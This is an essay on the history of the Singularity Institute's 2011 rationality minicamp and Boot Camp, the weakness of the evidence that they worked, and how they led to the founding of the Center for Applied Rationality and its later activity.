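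The most damaging complaint came from a participant who liked the camp but said that the sessions on forming accurate beliefs, though they had seemed right, hadn't directly improved their everyday reasoning. They said the social training had worked immediately, and that strangers now smiled at them on the street. But they doubted that the institute should specialise in social training, and thought the best thing about the week was making friends with like-minded people.

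### How much the evidence is worth

Readers first criticised the numbers. One said that people give almost anything a 7 out of 10, so a median of 7 for improved rationality means very little without a comparison. The organisers mostly agreed. In their weekly test sessions, the ratings on feedback forms barely changed from session to session, even when people visibly enjoyed some more than others.

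Another reader asked for evidence that a Christian retreat couldn't produce just as easily, since people come back from those full of enthusiasm too. The organisers answered that participants would be able to explain the maths behind what they did, and someone replied that a well-run retreat could manage that as well. Several participants answered with specific changes in their lives, such as new habits and better use of their time. Few people come home from a religious retreat calculating the value of information, but an ordinary productivity course would be a fairer comparison, because people might well come home from one with better habits too.

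The participants were also unusual before they arrived. Salamon had more than four times as many applicants as places and chose the people she most wanted, and Muehlhauser told one participant that they had looked for relatively extroverted people. Many such people would have had a good year anyway. A former Visiting Fellow remembered leaving with the same feeling that their life had changed, and said that most of that feeling had faded within months.

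Salamon knew about these problems and had started a better study. The participants and a comparison group of applicants rejected in the final round of selection filled in a long survey about income, happiness, anxiety and friendships, which she planned to repeat after a year. She had considered choosing participants at random but decided against it for the first camp, so the comparison group was probably weaker to begin with. To allow for this, she noted which rejected applicants had come closest to getting in, since they should resemble the participants most.

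The follow-up would have been much better evidence than the exit survey. Yudkowsky at first thought it was under way, but in April 2012 he corrected himself, saying that a volunteer was following up the Boot Camp and that nobody was yet following up the minicamp. The results don't appear to be public.

Even this study would have measured how people's lives were going, not how well they reasoned. When a reader said rationalists ought to measure rationality before and after a course, the organisers asked for help. They said they couldn't just use the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles in which the obvious answer is wrong. Anyone who has taken a test like that once is better prepared the second time.

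One reader proposed a cleverer test, based on a classic experiment in which people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and assumed that the writers believed what they had written, even when they knew the writers hadn't chosen their positions. The reader suggested showing participants essays by people whose real opinions the testers knew, and asking what each writer believed. Participants couldn't pass by spotting the bias and ignoring the essay, because an essay is some evidence of what its writer thinks, and they would have to judge how strong that evidence was.

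Muehlhauser planned one sound test with neutral judges, but it would have tested only his fashion advice. Several participants had sent him photographs of themselves before and after the advice, and he was going to ask strangers which look they preferred without telling them which was which.

The institute said the minicamp had paid for itself through later donations from participants who probably wouldn't have given nearly as much otherwise. Reinhart, who had worried that the institute was a little like a religion, came away thinking much better of it and its leaders. None of this shows that the participants reasoned better, and the donations gave the institute a reason to care about participants' enthusiasm.

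### The Boot Camp's missing results

Before the Boot Camp, the organisers said they would write a detailed curriculum and postmortem and expected to publish most of it. No postmortem or A/B test results seem to be public, so it isn't clear that Murray ever ran the tests. In April 2012 someone hoped to report on the Boot Camp's participants within a month, but that report doesn't seem to have appeared either.

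The public evidence is Yudkowsky's remark that the Boot Camp was less successful than the minicamp. An organiser blamed this partly on "specific managers performing worse than others", without naming them. A participant's explanations were that only people with a whole summer free could come, so they were younger and had less going on in their lives, and that the crowded house became unpleasant to live in after a few weeks.

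Another reader raised an objection that nobody in the discussion answered well. Those reasons explain why people might enjoy a camp less, but young people with few commitments should gain more from training, and they had ten times as much of it. If the longer camp was less successful, either the lessons did little or the organisers were judging success by how much people enjoyed themselves.

Some of the Boot Camp's participants did well afterwards. One started a company with others from the camp, closed it after spending a couple of months and less than $100, and within a year was working on the new SimCity game. They thought the camp had helped a lot but didn't give it all the credit, because they had been "pretty awesome beforehand".

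The camp also took up the staff's time. *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025), a LessWrong post about the community's fear of AI, briefly mentions the Boot Camp under its later nickname, the Rationality Mega Camp. The writer, who joined the community in 2011, recalls that the institute was so absorbed in the camp and the fellows program that it got little research done, and that some big donors were becoming annoyed. This is one person's memory after 14 years, but it fits Karnofsky's complaint at the time that the institute had little to show for its work.

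## How did these programs lead to the Center for Applied Rationality?

By late August 2011, as the Boot Camp was ending, the institute had decided that another organisation should run the next one. In the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), its first such plan, the staff saw an opportunity to "spin off rationality training to another organization" and concentrate on Friendly AI research. They set a goal of encouraging a new organisation to teach much as the minicamp and the Boot Camp had. They listed it among ways to make the institute run better, next to audited accounts and a whistleblower policy, so they were apparently thinking mainly about what the institute would gain by giving up the camps.

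Vassar signed the letter at the front of the plan. He wrote about research, community and transparency, but did not mention the camps or a new organisation. Muehlhauser, then an intern, did most of the work on the plan, spending more than a hundred hours on it with the rest of the staff before the board ratified it. Vassar's signature shows that he accepted the handover, but not that it was his idea.

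In MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012), the staff said their main reason for separating rationality education from AI risk work was "branding confusion". Many people who liked one didn't see what it had to do with the other, and two organisations would let them support whichever they preferred. One LessWrong reader thought the split would protect rationality too, because sceptics who regarded the Singularity as a fringe belief might otherwise dismiss both. Another guessed that rationality training could eventually pay for itself in every major city, which would be wonderful but would leave the institute with little attention for anything else.

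The staff didn't want a complete break, however. They expected the new organisation to bring "significant funding" to work on existential risk.

Some of the groundwork may predate the plan. Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* traces CFAR's legal existence to a "Feynman Foundation", whose founding documents date from 18 July 2011, in the middle of the Boot Camp. The foundation changed its name to the Center for Applied Rationality a year later. Either someone was already preparing a separate organisation by then, during the camp, or the founders later took over a shell set up for another purpose. The timeline also says the US tax authorities approved it as a charity on 26 July 2011, only eight days after the founding documents, but Muehlhauser described the approval as recent in July 2012. He is probably right, and the 2011 date may be when the exemption took effect.

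### The staff changes

Murray, who designed the Boot Camp, resigned at the end of the summer. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser says Murray left for a business opportunity connected with his interest in making people more effective. Murray therefore had no visible part in what came after the Boot Camp.

Muehlhauser had been living in Los Angeles and had assumed he wasn't special enough to apply even as an unpaid Visiting Fellow, until Louie Helm, a volunteer, persuaded him over Skype. He arrived in April 2011, became a researcher at the end of the summer and was executive director by November, within nine months of first contacting the institute. When a LessWrong reader asked whether promoting a recent intern to the top job looked bad, he answered that the institute put people where they could do the most good, however long they had been there. He wanted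 the institute to move from building a movement to doing AI research, and getting rid of the rationality training was a large part of that change.

Vassar was starting a medical company, later known as MetaMed. He had suggested several months earlier that he stop taking a salary, and at first he kept the title of president because he would still be networking for the institute. In January 2012, he "officially left his role as President", according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012). He kept ties to the institute, whose *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) thanks him for helping to make that year's Singularity Summit a success. But his new work was closer to the Persistent Problems Group, his proposed panel on subjects such as diet, than to the camps.

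In January 2012, the institute also restarted the Visiting Fellows program, which would now take one or two people at a time instead of a houseful. The first was a Princeton philosophy undergraduate who came for a week.

### From essays to exercises

The camps were only one of CFAR's origins. In 2009 Yudkowsky had written a series of LessWrong essays, *The Craft and the Community*, about how people might train one another in rationality as a craft. He wanted an independent community to do this. In one essay he warned that schools of rationality could multiply without any evidence that they worked. Such a school could have satisfied customers and healthy finances without improving its graduates' reasoning.

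In another, he proposed that every teacher of rationality should have a serious job or hobby outside teaching. According to Salamon's summary in *Comment reply*, a later essay on CFAR's shortcomings, nobody was to get more respect for their teaching than for their achievements elsewhere. This would make it harder for teachers to judge themselves by how much their students admired them.

Yudkowsky also helped start the new organisation. Salamon (2025) recalls in *What’s going on at CFAR?* that she worked on it "initially at Eliezer's suggestion". In December 2011 the two of them, with some help from Muehlhauser, were planning what they called "Rationality Org". They spent even more time writing lessons and trying them on different groups. They expected to launch in late 2012 or early 2013.

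In January 2012 they advertised for people to help write the curriculum. They compared learning rationality from LessWrong to learning baseball from essays about technique, and said they wanted people to practice. Even the best of them had plenty to gain from it. Salamon said she used many obviously useful habits, such as running cheap tests, about a tenth as often as she should.

They had finished only one session, on sunk costs, meaning money or effort you have already spent and can't get back. The advertisement mentions a poker player who has bet $200 in earlier rounds. She may be tempted to keep betting so that the $200 isn't wasted, but it is in the pot whatever she does. She should compare the cost of the next bet with her chance of winning the pot. Participants did as many short exercises like this as they could in three minutes, then worked in pairs to find sunk costs in their own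 past and probable future. The work in pairs was important because it is much easier to spot a mistake on a worksheet than in your own life.

To prepare each session, the team had to choose a skill, work out what thinking it involved, and invent exercises that made people think that way. They then had to write many examples, add explanations, and choose three things for participants to do or watch for over the following week. The session had to fit into 90 minutes. The team would try it on people new to the material, make large changes, and try it again. Writing the examples was a bottleneck, because people who were good at inventing exercises weren't necessarily good at thinking of twenty stories to go with them.

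This was more systematic than the Boot Camp. The team would have learned whether a session held people's attention and whether they understood it, but the advertisement describes no test of whether participants later stopped committing the sunk cost fallacy.

The first idea was apparently to send finished lessons to LessWrong's local groups so they could teach themselves. That would have been cheap and could have reached far more people than courses held in a house in Berkeley. Someone who had worked on the lessons later explained that it was hard to write materials that worked without a skilled professional instructor. The new organisation instead kept the residential course, which reached only a couple of dozen people at a time.

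By spring 2012 the project had a new working name, the Center for Modern Rationality. Its recruiters were looking for teachers, programmers and even consultants who had run courses for adults on subjects such as Italian cooking, according to *Center for Modern Rationality currently hiring*. They wanted teachers who would be sceptical about what worked and measure the results. The team invited people in the Bay Area to try out draft lessons on Saturdays and offered prizes for new exercises. The institute announced the final name, Center for Applied Rationality, in early May.

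### The paid minicamps of 2012

The new organisation ran its first three courses that summer. Two were three-day camps, on 11–13 May and 22–24 June, and cost $650. The third lasted eight days, from 21 to 28 July, and cost $1,500. *Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness* lists Yudkowsky, Salamon, Muehlhauser, Critch, Julia Galef and Michael Smith as the instructors. The newcomers were Smith and Galef, who later wrote *The Scout Mindset*.

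The organisers kept much of the 2011 minicamp, including the shared lodging, the Fermi calculations and the advice on clothes and body language. They also used the 2011 exit survey to advertise the new courses. They planned five hours of core sessions a day, with soccer, poker and karaoke in between. Existential risk was now an optional topic for one-on-one meetings.

Nobody repeated the ten-week format. Short courses suited people with jobs, and running several of them weeks apart let the instructors improve lessons from one group to the next.

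The fees didn't cover the costs. The organisers expected to pay about $115 per person per night for food and lodging, or $460 for the four nights of a three-day camp, leaving $190 of each $650 fee. With two dozen participants paying in full, they would have about $4,600 left. But each camp took about five people more than a month to prepare, and most of them were paid $3,000 a month, so preparation cost roughly $15,000. A weekend camp would lose about $10,000, although the organisers could reuse some of the preparation.

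The fees gave the institute a little evidence that it had lacked in 2011, when the minicamp was free. People who paid $650 must have expected something in return, though not necessarily better reasoning. One participant in the May camp remembered thinking at the time that the apparent benefits were "almost all selection effects" and that the real attraction was meeting people from the internet. Years later, the same person thought CFAR had come up with a handful of techniques that seemed real.

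### Who founded CFAR?

Critch writes in *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)* that he co-founded CFAR "between 2011 and 2012" with Salamon, Galef and Smith. CFAR named the same four people in a statement reproduced in the EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*, which lists Smith as Valentine Smith, the name he later used. Two of the four founders, Salamon and Critch, had taught at the 2011 minicamp.

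Neither list includes Vassar. The institute's progress reports for December 2011 and January 2012 don't connect him with the project either, though they include details as minor as who set up the donor database. He was still president in name for most of that time, so the staff would probably have mentioned him if he had been doing much of the planning. Yudkowsky is also missing from the lists of founders, but the staff credited him in the December report with planning the organisation and writing lessons.

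Vassar did influence CFAR indirectly. Salamon wrote in 2025 that he had taught her and many others "a bunch about rationality" when she joined the community in 2008. She was later the main person building CFAR, so some of what he taught her probably reached its classes. She also credits Yudkowsky, and doesn't say which of CFAR's early lessons, if any, came from Vassar.

### Muehlhauser's verdict

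In July 2012 Muehlhauser reviewed the institute's progress on each goal in its strategic plan. He called setting up CFAR "perhaps the single most impressive thing we did this year", because dozens of smaller pieces had to work. By then CFAR had charity status, a website and a series of retreats with very good reviews.

The institute was also "a bit behind" where he had hoped it would be, largely because it had put so much into CFAR. The staff had done little to estimate the current level of risk from AI, and Yudkowsky's books on rationality were on hold. Yudkowsky had planned to return full-time to AI once CFAR was running, but in July Muehlhauser still listed this as a future step. Donors were anxious to see more AI research, and one had failed to pay a pledge of $46,000 despite repeated reminders. However, the institute had published more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all previous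 years combined.

Muehlhauser also wrote that the institute had been "in pretty bad shape" when he and Helm arrived in April 2011, during Vassar's presidency. They had found "an incredible number of holes" to dig it out of, and several remained. He wrote that setting up CFAR had been a joy by comparison, because they could give it the right tools and procedures from the beginning. He was reviewing his own work while raising money, so he had some reason to make the institute's earlier condition sound bad. But he also admitted several failures, and the plan he had helped write a year earlier included goals as basic as giving staff job descriptions and securing credit so that the institute could reliably make payroll.

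The separation took a while. In July 2012 donors could still earmark gifts for CFAR within the institute's fundraising drive. By December CFAR was preparing to run its own drive.

### CFAR since 2012

CFAR later tried to measure its effects. According to Wikipedia's *Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR's survey of participants indicated that workshops made people less neurotic and more confident of their own effectiveness, but neither is the same as reasoning well. The staff also devised a score for how much participants could contribute to important causes before and after training, but found it too unwieldy and awkward to use regularly. A three-week Summer Fellows program for MIRI in July 2015 was a more concrete success. MIRI's director called it a "resounding success", and Open Philanthropy, a large funder, understood that it had helped MIRI recruit staff, although the funder had doubts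 about CFAR's management. In *Comment reply*, Salamon concluded that CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped towards a real art of rationality. She wrote that the staff had kept lessons that participants liked and seemed changed by, without checking enough whether they helped anyone with hard problems outside the classroom. In her view, AI safety was a poor test of this because progress took so long to see, whereas the staff could quickly see whether a class had persuaded someone to work on it. For instance, she had promoted an exercise in which people argued with themselves about AI risk, partly because it often persuaded them. She later decided that people often used the exercise to talk themselves into things they already wanted to believe.

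According to CFAR (2025), it was active from 2012 to 2020 and then quiet until mid-2025. About 1,900 people had attended its longer programs. In November 2025 CFAR held its first mainline workshop since 2022, and it scheduled another for January 2026 in Texas. *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced a third for 30 September to 4 October in the Bay Area. About two thirds of the material comes from the old workshops, but the instructors now work part-time, and Salamon no longer presents the training as a way to help with AI risk. CFAR missed its latest fundraising goal. Salamon has said that if the new approach can't cover its costs, she will close CFAR rather than return to the old one.
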